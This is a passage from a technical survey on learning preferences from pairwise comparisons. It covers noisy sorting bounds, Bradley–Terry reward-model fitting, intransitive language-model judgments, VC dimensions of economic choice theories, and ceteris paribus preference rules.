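repeats are enough to identify the preferred outcome with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that knows the error rate can save questions by stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead of the other. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give a bound on the average number of questions this takes. The table uses δ = 0.05.

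| Probability of the more likely answer | Margin γ | Fixed number of repeats | Average with early stopping, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 47 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 185 | 40 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 18,445 | 3,700 |

In the first row, the learner stops when one answer is two ahead. Stopping early cuts the number of repeats by a factor of about five, but with or without it, that number still grows like 1/γ² for small margins. No fixed number of repeats is therefore enough for every pair, which is also why Ge and colleagues' impossibility result holds.

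Researchers who study noisy ranking therefore set a goal that allows mistakes about near-ties. An ε-maximum is an outcome that the person would choose over each of the others with probability at least ½ − ε. In an ε-ranking, the person would choose any outcome over any lower-placed one with probability at least ½ − ε. Here ε limits how serious each mistake can be, whereas in the PAC definition used so far it limits the share of pairs the learner gets wrong.

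### Finding the best outcome and the full ranking

Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*, determined how the number of comparisons needed depends on the type of transitivity. The learner chooses each pair based on the earlier answers. The table shows how the number of comparisons grows with n, the number of outcomes, for fixed ε and δ. The n² entries for ranking may leave out a logarithmic factor.

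| Assumption | ε-maximum | ε-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | n² | n² |
| Medium transitivity | n | n² |
| Strong transitivity | n | n² |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | n | n log n |

Even the best outcome can be hard to find under weak transitivity. Suppose that every flat except the top one always loses to the flat ranked directly above it, and that all other comparisons are almost coin tosses. Only the top flat is an ε-maximum, since every other flat has one opponent that always beats it. To rule out a flat, the learner has to find that opponent among the n − 1 others, and finding it moves the learner only one place up the ranking. Medium transitivity excludes this example, because if each flat always beats the next one down, it must also always beat the one after that.

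*Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, by Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, gives a simple method for finding an ε-maximum under strong transitivity. The learner keeps a current favourite, compares it with each of the other outcomes in turn, and replaces it if the challenger wins by a clear margin. The favourite never gets worse, so if the best outcome fails to replace it, the favourite must already be within ε of the best. Strong transitivity then ensures that no other outcome beats it by more than ε. The learner repeats each comparison (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ) times, which comes to about 8,100 answers in total for the eight flats at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A refined version avoids the ln n factor by first comparing the outcomes with one good outcome and discarding most of them.

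Ranking is harder because a single important pair can be hidden among many unimportant ones. The proof in the same paper uses a model in which the top outcome always beats the bottom one and every other comparison is almost a coin toss. Any order that puts the top outcome above the bottom one is acceptable, but the learner has to find this pair among n(n−1)/2. With n²/20 comparisons, it cannot achieve a 7/8 probability of being right. The model satisfies strong transitivity but not the triangle inequality, under which many tiny margins cannot add up to a large one.

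When both conditions hold, a learner can insert outcomes into a ranked list using a noisy form of binary search. In 2017, Falahatgar and colleagues gave a ranking algorithm whose number of comparisons is within a factor of (log log n)³ of their lower bound, which is of order (n log n)/ε². The 2018 paper removed that factor.

If no transitivity condition holds, the learner can still rank outcomes by Borda score, the probability that the person chooses an outcome over a randomly selected alternative. The learner can estimate an outcome's score by comparing it with random others, so with n outcomes, finding one with nearly the highest score takes on the order of n comparisons, and ranking them all by score takes on the order of n log n. But the outcome that beats each of the others more often than not may not have the highest score. For example, if Q beats both C and B with probability 0.55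 and C always beats B, then Q scores 0.55 and C scores 0.725.

Strong transitivity also helps a learner estimate the choice probabilities themselves. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under strong transitivity, the average squared error of the best estimates shrinks like 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under medium or weak transitivity, no meaningful estimate is possible from the same data.

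### Sorting when every answer may be wrong

Random slips are easier to handle than near-ties because no pair has a very small margin. In the standard model of noisy sorting, each answer is wrong with the same probability p < ½, and repeated answers are independent. Repeating every comparison in an ordinary sorting algorithm about log n times would give a correct ranking with high probability, at a cost of order n(log n)². Feige, Raghavan and colleagues reduced this to n log n in 1994. Gu and Xu found the exact constant, showing that for large n the best possible number is approximately

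(1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))) n log₂ n,

where I(p) is the number of bits of information in one noisy answer. The first term is the cost of getting enough information to identify the ranking. The second is the cost of checking each pair of neighbours until the risk of any mistake is small. At p = 0.1, the two terms in brackets are 1.88 and 0.39. Ranking 1,024 flats then takes about 23,300 answers, compared with about 10,200 when there are no errors.

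The result changes if a person who makes a mistake gives the same wrong answer every time. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Perfect sorting is then impossible, because two neighbours in the ranking compare in the same way with every other outcome, and only the direct answer shows which is better. With 1,024 flats and p = 0.1, about 102 of the answers comparing neighbours are wrong. The best achievable ranking has a total displacement proportional to n and puts every outcome within order log n places of its true position.

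Braverman and Mossel had shown that the order that contradicts the fewest answers meets both limits. They found this order in polynomial time, although the same problem is NP-hard when the contradictions are not random. But the running time they guarantee is n^(3 + f(p)), where f(p) is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, or about 270,000 at p = 0.1. For p < ¼, an algorithm by Geissmann and colleagues meets both limits in time of order n log n. It inserts outcomes in batches that double the length of the list, using noisy binary search to find each outcome's approximate place. After each batch, it re-sorts the list locally so that the errors do not build up.

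### Estimating Bradley–Terry scores

Many learners cannot choose or repeat their questions and have to fit a model to the comparisons they are given. For Bradley–Terry scores, the usual method is maximum likelihood estimation, which minimises the reward-model loss described earlier. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The error bound given earlier for this estimate comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The bound weights errors by the matrix Σ, which the paper treats as the covariance of the data.

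Suppose that 99 per cent of the pairs differ only in quiet and 1 per cent only in the balcony. If e_q and e_b are the errors in the two weights, the bound limits

√(0.99e_q² + 0.01e_b²).

If this is at most 0.05, the weight for quiet is accurate to within about 0.05, but the weight for a balcony could be wrong by 0.5. The balcony error has little effect on predicting answers to similar pairs, because most of them do not involve balconies.

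Uncertainty about a weight matters more if the learner uses the scores to pick the best outcome. Suppose it estimates a weight of 0.5 for quiet and 0.6 for a balcony. It will pick B over Q, although the true weight of a balcony could be as low as 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that there are problems in which picking the outcome with the highest estimated score has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however large the sample is. They instead score each outcome by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. In this example, Q scores 0.45 and B scores 0.1, so the learner picks Q. If the data cover the relevant directions, the loss from this method shrinks like √((m + log(1/δ))/n) for m features and n comparisons.

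They also studied rankings of K responses. The developers of InstructGPT, an early chat-style language model, split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. The resulting estimates converge to the true weights, but maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking gives estimates with a smaller variance.

### What fitting recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data and ask when a Bradley–Terry model can describe them. Let P(x, y) be the share of records in which x is the chosen outcome and y the rejected one. The conditional preference distribution is

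ω(x ≻ y) = P(x, y) / (P(x, y) + P(y, x)).

If Q beats C in 30 records and C beats Q in 10, then ω(Q ≻ C) = 0.75. In the full definition, each record also has a context, such as the prompt to a language model, and the probabilities are conditional on that context.

A Bradley–Terry model fits this distribution exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y)/P(y, x) = h(x)/h(y)

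for every pair in the data. The score is then ln h. This is a general form of the rule that odds multiply.

The condition always holds if the chosen and rejected outcomes come from two independent sources. Suppose the chosen flat is Q, C or B with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected flat, drawn separately, is Q, C or B with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Dividing each flat's first probability by its second gives h = 3 for Q, 1 for C and 0.2 for B, so ω(Q ≻ C) is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Conversely, any preference distribution that fits the model could have come from two independent sources.

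Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether the good and bad responses in a dataset are independent. If someone produced each good response by editing the bad one, the two are dependent, and the model may be wrong. But dependence is only a warning sign, because dependent data can also have a preference distribution that fits the model.

When no scores fit exactly, training finds those that minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The average weights each pair by its frequency in the data, so the result depends on which pairs people compared.

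A cycle shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a person chooses Q over C, C over B, and B over Q, each with probability 0.75. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores are equal. If the data contain no comparisons of B with Q, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that the person will choose Q over B with probability 0.9, although the true probability is 0.25. If the missing pair is C and B instead, the model ranks B first, then Q, then C.

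Pukdee and colleagues tested this part of the theory on simulated data with 16 items. They altered the choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. The learned scores approached the best-fitting scores with both the original and the altered probabilities. The table shows the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, in percentage points.

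| Comparisons | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

More data reduced the error in both cases, but a gap of nearly four points remained at the largest sample size.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is correct, the sample size needed depends on the size of the score differences and on which pairs the data contain. Pukdee and colleagues measure the second factor with the connectivity λ mentioned earlier. For any two scoring functions f and g in the class, they divide the average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the training pairs by the variance of f − g over the test outcomes, and λ is the smallest value of this ratio over all f and g. If λ is low, two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still score the test outcomes very differently. If each item has its own score,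 λ measures how well connected the graph of compared items is.

They prove that, with high probability, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

Pr(true score gap ≥ k) − D·K/(k²λ)

for every k > 0. Here D is a constant, and K depends on the complexity of the class and typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Keeping this guarantee unchanged when λ halves therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Halving all the score gaps takes sixteen times as many if λ stays the same. These factors describe an upper bound on the error, and a real learner may do better.

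In further simulations, the rejected responses ranged from very poor to nearly as good as the best. Both extremes gave low connectivity and low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped when the score gaps were large but made little difference when they were small.

The experiment with four real datasets, whose accuracies appeared earlier, included measurements of both factors.

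| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

The two datasets with low connectivity contain mainly safety comparisons, while the test pairs, from UltraFeedback, cover general requests. Connectivity separates these two from the others but doesn't predict the order of accuracy within each group. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger score gap, yet its accuracy is slightly lower. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test data. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

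### Cycles in real comparisons

Recent evidence shows that contradictions are often too systematic to be noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers repeated each question with different wordings and with the two items in both orders.

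They measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong transitivity and compared this with the shortfall expected from sampling error alone. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, and remained so when they analysed each wording and order separately. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Most of the violations may not be cycles like this one, because probabilities can violate strong transitivity and still be consistent with a ranking.

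Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several rankings, like those of a group of people. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with an extra parameter for random answers, and this mixture often predicted new answers better than a single Bradley–Terry model did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across the seven models and was 2.6 for a set of human answers.

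These numbers may reflect errors rather than different values. Describing one model's answers about city populations took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, although only one ranking is correct, so those components must reflect different errors. The fitting method was also less reliable on simulated data with five components than with four or fewer. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found only one ranking, so a mixture does not explain any violations there.

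Cyclic answers also affect language models trained to judge other models' responses. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a way to clean these judges' training data by removing comparisons that cause cycles. This reduced the judges' intransitivity by 13.78 per cent but raised their agreement with people by only 0.6 per cent.

The best human data on intransitivity come from competitions, where the winner of a match is treated as the "preferred" option. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) studied professional tennis and the computer game StarCraft II. Tennis results were largely transitive. In StarCraft II, where players choose between strategies that counter one another, they estimated with their best model that more than 70 per cent of triples of players violate stochastic transitivity. They use a strong version of the condition, which a triple can violate without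 forming a cycle. People's preferences could also violate transitivity when they compare options on several criteria, but match results don't show how often this happens.

Lee and Chen model preferences without assuming a ranking. They put the log-odds for all pairs in a table and assume that a few underlying patterns approximately determine it. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which each log-odds value is the difference between two scores. Additional patterns can represent cycles, and the learner can still infer the answers for some pairs from others. If the complexity of the table stays fixed and people compare a constant fraction of the pairs, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities shrinks like 1/√n, which is slower than the 1/n rate under strong transitivity.

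## Which economic theories of choice can be learned?

In Basu and Echenique's story of the theorist and the journal editor, the theorist writes the questionnaire but cannot alter the subject's answers. She could choose questions that her theory shatters, meaning that every possible pattern of answers is consistent with the theory. The editor can prevent this by requiring more questions than the theory's VC dimension, because for any questionnaire of that length, some pattern of answers contradicts the theory. The sample needed for learning also grows with the VC dimension, so a theory that is harder to refute in this sense is also harder to learn.

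### Preferences with a single peak

Basu and Echenique give single-peaked preferences as an example of an easily refuted theory. The options lie on a line, and a person's utility rises up to their ideal point and falls beyond it. Basu and Echenique argue that this theory cannot shatter any two questions.

Suppose the flat-hunter has an ideal floor area and always prefers the flat that is closer to it. Choosing 60 m² over 80 m² implies an ideal below 70 m², and choosing 110 m² over 50 m² implies an ideal above 80 m², so no such person can give both answers. Any two questions rule out some combination of answers in this way, so the VC dimension is 1.

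However, the argument fails under their own definition, which lets utility fall faster on one side of the ideal than on the other. Someone who needs 60 m² for their furniture and slightly dislikes cleaning more than that would choose 60 over 80 and 110 over 50. The VC dimension of this wider class is infinite. Suppose the ideal is 60 and the questions are "59 or 61?", "58 or 62?", "57 or 63?" and so on. If the person ranks both options in each question below both options in the question before, utility has a single peak at 60, whichever option they prefer within each question. Every pattern of answers is therefore possible, and smaller steps allow a list of any length.

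### Three theories of choice under uncertainty

Basu and Echenique's main results concern choices in which the person does not know the probabilities. Each option, called an act, pays a certain amount in each of S possible states of the world. Basu and Echenique assume that the person is risk-neutral (values money in proportion to its amount), so the learner only has to find out what the person believes about the states.

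Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows why economists have more than one theory of choice under uncertainty. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet pays 90 if a ball drawn from the urn matches a colour bet on. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

Under expected utility, the person assigns one probability to each state and prefers the act with the higher expected payoff. This theory cannot explain Ellsberg's choices, because preferring red to black requires red to be more likely than black, and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires black to be more likely than red.

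Max–min expected utility allows a set of probability distributions, called priors, and values each act at its lowest expected payoff under any of them. If the person thinks any number of the 60 balls could be black, a bet on red is worth 30 and a bet on black is worth 0. "Red or yellow" is worth 30 and "black or yellow" is worth 60, so the theory fits both of Ellsberg's choices.

Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with a capacity ν, which gives each event, or set of states, a number between 0 and 1. Adding states to an event never lowers its number, and the set of all states has the number 1, but the numbers for separate events need not add up. If x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ x_S are the payoffs of an act in descending order, its value is

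x_S + Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) ν(the i states with the highest payoffs),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1. For example, suppose that ν is ⅓ for red and ½ for "red or black". An act that pays 90 for red, 30 for black and nothing for yellow is then worth 30 × ½ + 60 × ⅓ = 35.

These theories differ in how much of the independence axiom they keep. The axiom states that a preference between two acts stays the same if we mix both with a third act in the same proportions. Expected utility requires this for every third act. Choquet expected utility requires it only when no two of the three acts rank any states in opposite orders, and max–min requires it only when the third act pays the same in every state. A weaker axiom allows more patterns of choice, and *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018), a conference version of the same work, describes the more flexible theories as more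 prone to overfitting.

### How the VC dimension depends on the number of states

The table follows Basu and Echenique's theorem, except that the values for expected utility are one lower than theirs.

| States | Expected utility | Choquet, at least | Choquet, at most | Max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | infinite |
| 10 | 9 | 252 | 1,025 | infinite |
| 20 | 19 | 184,756 | 1,048,577 | infinite |

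Expected utility is a weighted sum of payoffs with non-negative weights, so its VC dimension is S − 1 by the halfspace argument. Basu and Echenique give S. Their proof uses one question for each state, asking whether the subject prefers a payment of 1 in that state to a certain payment of 1/S. But no subject could refuse all S bets, because the S probabilities would each have to be below 1/S and could not add up to 1. Either way, the VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states.

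For Choquet expected utility, the lower bound on the VC dimension comes from bets on events that contain half of the states. Each bet wins ½ if the event happens and loses ½ if it does not, so the person accepts it when the event's capacity ν is at least ½. None of these events contains another, so the capacity can be above or below ½ for each one independently. With 20 states there are 184,756 such events. By the earlier estimate of 1.6 comparisons per unit of VC dimension, reducing the error to 10 per cent could take about 297,000 random comparisons.

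Basu and Echenique first proved an upper bound of (S!)²(2S + 1), which is about 277 trillion for ten states. They then reduced it to 2^S + 1 with an observation they credit to Burkhard Schipper. An act's value is a weighted sum of the capacity's 2^S numbers, with weights that depend only on the act, so a version of the halfspace argument applies.

Under max–min with two states, only the lowest and highest probabilities of the first state matter, and each question sets a linear condition on these two numbers. Three questions give three lines, which divide the plane into at most seven regions, but shattering them would require eight, one for each combination of answers. Two questions can be shattered. For example, someone offered the acts (−1, 2) and (2, −1) accepts the first if the highest probability is at most ⅔ and the second if the lowest is at least ⅓, so all four combinations of answers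 are possible. With a single prior, nobody could refuse both acts.

With three states, the person can have a separate reason for refusing each bet. The next table gives the expected payoffs of three bets under three priors.

| Prior (probabilities of the three states) | Bet 1: (4, 15, −3) | Bet 2: (8, 12, −4) | Bet 3: (12, 7, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.020, 0.647) | −0.31 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
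| (0.132, 0.132, 0.736) | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.015, 0.254, 0.731) | 1.67 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

Each prior makes exactly one bet unattractive. Someone who considers only the first and third priors refuses bets 1 and 3 and accepts bet 2. Choosing other priors from the table produces any other pattern of refusals, and someone who thinks the states equally likely accepts all three bets. The same construction works for any number of bets. In Basu and Echenique's proof, the bets lie on a curve such as (r, 1 − r², r² − r) for r between 0 and 1, and each bet in any finite list from the curve has a prior under which it alone loses on average. Max–min therefore shatters sets of every size. Adding more states does not prevent this, because the person can ignore all but three.

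### Which restrictions make max–min learnable

The proof uses a new prior for every refused bet, so restricting the set of priors can make the VC dimension finite. Basu and Echenique suggest limiting the number of extreme points, the priors that are not mixtures of others in the set. With S states, K extreme points are described by KS probabilities, and the answer to each question depends on at most K² linear comparisons among them. Counting the regions these comparisons create shows that the VC dimension is at most of order KS log K.

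A stronger restriction is that the person mixes a single prior with complete ignorance. An act is then worth 1 − c times its expected payoff under that prior plus c times its lowest payoff, for some c between 0 and 1. This is a weighted sum of S + 1 numbers with non-negative weights, so the VC dimension is at most S.

A third way to describe the priors is by lower limits on the probability of each event. If these limits ν form a convex capacity, meaning that ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) is always at least ν(A) + ν(B), the lowest expected payoff equals the Choquet value. The VC dimension is then at most 2^S + 1.

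Reducing the number of parameters does not always make a model learnable because, as Basu and Echenique point out, some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension. The standard example is a model that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ωx), which can fit any labels on suitable points if the frequency ω is high enough. They also note that dropping the assumption of risk neutrality would raise the VC dimension of all three theories, because one would also have to learn the person's utility for money.

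### Choice over time

Chase and Prasad study choices between plans that pay a known amount in each of T periods. In the theories they consider, a person multiplies each payoff by a discount weight that falls with delay and prefers the plan with the higher total. The VC dimension depends heavily on the form the weights can take. If they can be any decreasing sequence, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1, about the same as for weighted sums in general.

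Economists usually assume one of three formulas for the weight in period t. Exponential discounting uses δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1 + αt), with α above 0, and describes people who are more impatient about a one-day delay from today than about a one-day delay from day 365. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting uses 1 in the first period and βδ^(t−1) afterwards, with β also between 0 and 1. Chase and Prasad prove that under all three formulas the VC dimension grows only like log₂(T − 1).

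Under exponential discounting, the difference in value between two plans is δ times a polynomial in δ of degree at most T − 1. This polynomial has at most T − 1 roots, and the preference can change only at a root. So n questions can have at most n(T − 1) + 1 patterns of answers, whereas shattering them requires 2ⁿ. With ten years of monthly payments, T is 120, and 11 questions can have at most 1,310 patterns, fewer than the 2,048 required. The VC dimension is therefore at most 10, compared with at least 119 for arbitrary decreasing weights.

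For the lower bound, Chase and Prasad list all 2ⁿ answer patterns so that each differs from the next in one answer, then choose plans whose polynomials have roots where those answers change. Hyperbolic discounting reduces to the same case after multiplying out the denominators. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has an extra parameter, β, which adds little, and Chase and Prasad's count limits its VC dimension to at most 14 when T is 120. Finding parameters that fit the data means solving polynomial inequalities, which a known algorithm does in polynomial time.

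### Larger menus and tests of consumer demand

People often choose from more than two options. Choosing Q from a menu of Q, C and B shows that Q is preferred to C and B, but not how C compares with B. Eight flats form 247 menus of two or more, and each additional flat roughly doubles the number of menus. Even so, Kalai's bound for a fixed ranking covers menus as well as pairs, and it grows only in proportion to the number of options.

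Basu and Echenique extend their results to menus using the P-dimension, a measure from Kalai. The P-dimension of a class is the largest n for which there are n menus, each with a specified choice, such that for every subset of these menus, some member of the class makes the specified choice on the menus in that subset and no others. They prove that the P-dimension is at least the VC dimension, so max–min with three states remains unlearnable. They also prove that the P-dimension is finite if the VC dimension is finite and menus have at most K options. A choice from such a menu depends on at most K(K − 1) comparisons, so the number of patterns of choice still grows only polynomially with the number of menus. Their count implies that larger menus raise the dimension by at most a factor of order log K.

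A shopper also chooses from a menu, which is every bundle of goods that fits the budget. Economists usually test a theory of demand by checking whether any preference the theory allows could have produced the recorded purchases. Federico Echenique showed in 2014 that this check is NP-hard for weak separability, under which preferences among one group of goods do not depend on the amounts of other goods. For example, a shopper's preference for tea over coffee would not depend on how many clothes they buy.

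Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, get round this problem by learning the shopper's demand before testing it:

1. Record purchases at randomly drawn prices, and fit a demand function that agrees with all of them.
2. Use a learnability theorem to find an ε such that the fitted function is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.
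3. Calculate a quantity that is zero for every demand function in the class. If spending on each good is always a fixed share of income, for example, the second derivative of demand with respect to income is zero.
4. Reject the theory if the quantity is larger than an error of ε could explain.

The test wrongly rejects a shopper who fits the theory with probability at most δ, and its chance of rejecting a shopper who doesn't fit it approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. It runs in polynomial time even for weak separability. The learnability theorem assumes a known limit on how fast demand changes with income.

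In simulations, 60 observations were enough to reject weak separability for every shopper who violated it. The same number was enough to reject the fixed-share theory for all but the mildest violation, which took 100. The simulations favoured the test because the simulated demand came from the same family of functions that the test fitted. Every simulated shopper violated the theory being tested, so the simulations did not measure false rejections. The method also cannot distinguish theories whose predictions differ only at kinks, such as expected utility and a variant that weights payoffs by their rank.

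### Committees and their winners

Salant shows that three-member committees are learnable from a number of comparisons proportional to n by proving that their VC dimension is at least 3(n − 2) and less than 99n. For the lower bound, Salant picks three options and compares each with all the other options. A different member decides the comparisons for each of the three, because one of the other two members ranks that option at the top and the other ranks it at the bottom, so their votes cancel.

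Simple counting gives an upper bound of 3n log₂ n, which is lower than 99n for up to about 8.6 billion options. For 1,024 flats, the VC dimension is therefore between 3,066 and 30,720, compared with 1,023 for a single ranking. Salant did not give an efficient way to find three rankings that fit the data.

Exact learning is much easier when the learner can see how each member votes. A teacher can then describe the whole committee with at most 3(n − 1) examples, where n is the number of flats. For 1,024 flats, that is at most 3,069 examples instead of all 523,776 pairs. If only the committee's decisions are visible, adding one new flat can require comparing it with every existing flat, whereas two comparisons are enough to place a new flat in a known ranking.

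In a 2001 version of the work on menus, Kalai conjectured that the choices of a large society are never learnable if they truly combine its members' preferences. Learnable here means that the number of examples needed is at most polynomial in n, the number of alternatives. Pairwise choices are always learnable in this sense because there are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the conjecture can apply only to choices from menus.

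A learner who only wants a good option needs far less data. Jha and Zick, in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, propose learning the solution to a group problem directly instead of learning everyone's preferences first. One example is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a majority vote. An approximate Condorcet winner only has to beat most options drawn from the distribution D. If the majority preference is a ranking, the best of 29 random flats can be found with 28 comparisons, and the probability that it is in the top tenth is above 95 per cent, however many flats there are.

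### When the experimenter chooses the questions

Both uses of the VC dimension assume the worst case. In testing, this is the questionnaire that makes the theory hardest to refute. In learning, it is the distribution of pairs that is hardest to learn from. An experimenter who wants to test or learn a preference would choose neither.

Three well-chosen questions can refute max–min, even though its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose someone accepts bets 1 and 3 from the table but refuses their average, (8, 11, −3). Under max–min, someone who accepts both bets expects neither to lose money under any of their priors, so the average cannot have a negative expected payoff either. An editor who can read the questionnaire could check whether it allows such a refutation, whatever its length. The editor can use the VC dimension to determine when length alone guarantees that a refutation is possible.

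In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed a measure called Area, which is the share of all possible answers to the actual questions that agree with a theory. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) gives an example with two goods in which 40/49 of the possible choices (about 82 per cent) are consistent with rational choice. A person choosing at random would usually pass this test, and adding a third good makes passing more likely. By contrast, only one in 6,700 ways of answering all 28 questions about the eight flats is consistent with a ranking.

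Learning is also easier when the experimenter chooses the questions. To find the discount factor δ under exponential discounting, an experimenter can offer a choice between 100 next period and a smaller amount now, and halve the range of possible values with each answer. Ten questions narrow δ to a range of about 0.001. Chase and Prasad show that the number of questions needed for this kind of search does not depend on T.

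Even max–min becomes manageable if the learner may get close comparisons wrong. With three states, the learner need only study acts whose lowest payoff is 0 and highest is 1, since shifting or rescaling all the payoffs changes an act's value in the same way. If the remaining payoff moves in steps of 0.1, there are 60 such acts. Four questions per act, each comparing it with a guaranteed payment, locate its value to within about 0.03. Any other act of this type differs from one of the 60 by at most 0.05 in one payoff, so its value differs by at most 0.05. So 240 questions determine the value of every act to within about 8 per cent of the gap between its highest and lowest payoffs. The construction that makes max–min unlearnable depends on much smaller differences. With 100 evenly spaced bets on the curve, the expected loss on a refused bet must be less than a ten-thousandth of the largest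 payoff.

The objection is weaker when the data come from outside an experiment. Basu and Echenique accept that an analyst who controls the questions, or knows how they arise, can avoid their negative result, but they stress that this knowledge must be precise. Field data may not even meet the assumptions of PAC learning. In Salant's example, a legislature compares each new proposal with the winner of the previous vote, so the pairs are not independent draws and the sample bounds do not apply.

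## Can preference rules stated in a language of features be learned?

People often explain their preferences with rules, such as "a quiet flat is better than a noisy one, other things being equal". Such a rule orders many pairs at once without giving anything a numerical weight, and it can leave other pairs uncompared. A learner that recovered someone's rules from their choices could predict new choices and give the person a description to read and correct. The number of comparisons needed to learn the rules depends mainly on their number and length.

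### The rule language

Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, gave these ceteris paribus rules a precise meaning. Sachdev uses a simplified version of their language. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as "quiet" or "not quiet", and a conjunction joins literals with "and". A rule p ≻ q compares two conjunctions. It entails a preference for outcome x over outcome y if

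- p is true and q is false in x,
- q is true and p is false in y, and
- x and y agree on every feature that p and q do not mention.

The rule "quiet ≻ central" therefore compares flats that are quiet but not central with flats that are central but not quiet. It entails Q ≻ C and QB ≻ CB. The rule "quiet ≻ central and balcony" entails three comparisons, because Q, QC and QB satisfy only the left side and CB satisfies only the right side.

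A literal on both sides of a rule acts as a condition. For example, "quiet and balcony ≻ quiet and no balcony" expresses a preference for balconies only in quiet flats. Adding the opposite rule for noisy flats gives the preference that no weighted sum of the three features could represent.

The rules must be restricted to outcomes that are otherwise equal. Suppose instead that "quiet is better" meant that every quiet flat is at least as good as every noisy one, and likewise for "central is better". Then Q would be at least as good as C because it is quiet, and C at least as good as Q because it is central. Doyle and colleagues prove that all outcomes satisfying some but not all of a person's wishes would then be equally good, so the rules could not describe someone who wants both features but cares more about one of them.

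A preference theory is a set of rules. Its meaning is the transitive closure of the comparisons the rules entail, that is, those comparisons plus any that follow from them by transitivity. A theory is consistent if it never entails both x ≻ y and y ≻ x. The table lists everything that follows from the two rules "central ≻ not central" and "quiet ≻ central".

| Source | Flats without a balcony | Flats with a balcony |
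|---|---|---|
| central ≻ not central | C ≻ 0, QC ≻ Q | CB ≻ B, QCB ≻ QB |
| quiet ≻ central | Q ≻ C | QB ≻ CB |
| Transitivity | Q ≻ 0, QC ≻ C, QC ≻ 0 | QB ≻ B, QCB ≻ CB, QCB ≻ B |

These 12 comparisons form two chains, QC ≻ Q ≻ C ≻ 0 and QCB ≻ QB ≻ CB ≻ B. The other 16 pairs remain uncompared because each contains one flat with a balcony and one without, and neither rule mentions balconies. The theory also entails every comparison that the rule "quiet ≻ not quiet" would entail, although it does not contain that rule. Doyle and colleagues prove more generally that a person who wants feature f and prefers feature g to f also wants g.

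### Recovering a theory from all its comparisons

Sachdev first considers a learner that knows the answer for every pair. The exact-learning procedure writes each outcome as a string of 0s and 1s, so that Q ≻ C becomes 100 ≻ 010, and then looks for more general rules:

1. Group the comparisons in which the same features change in the same direction.
2. Within each group, find comparisons that differ in only one of the unchanged features, and replace the value of that feature with a wildcard (?). For example, 100 ≻ 010 and 101 ≻ 011 become 10? ≻ 01?.
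3. Repeat this for each unchanged feature, merging rules that become identical.
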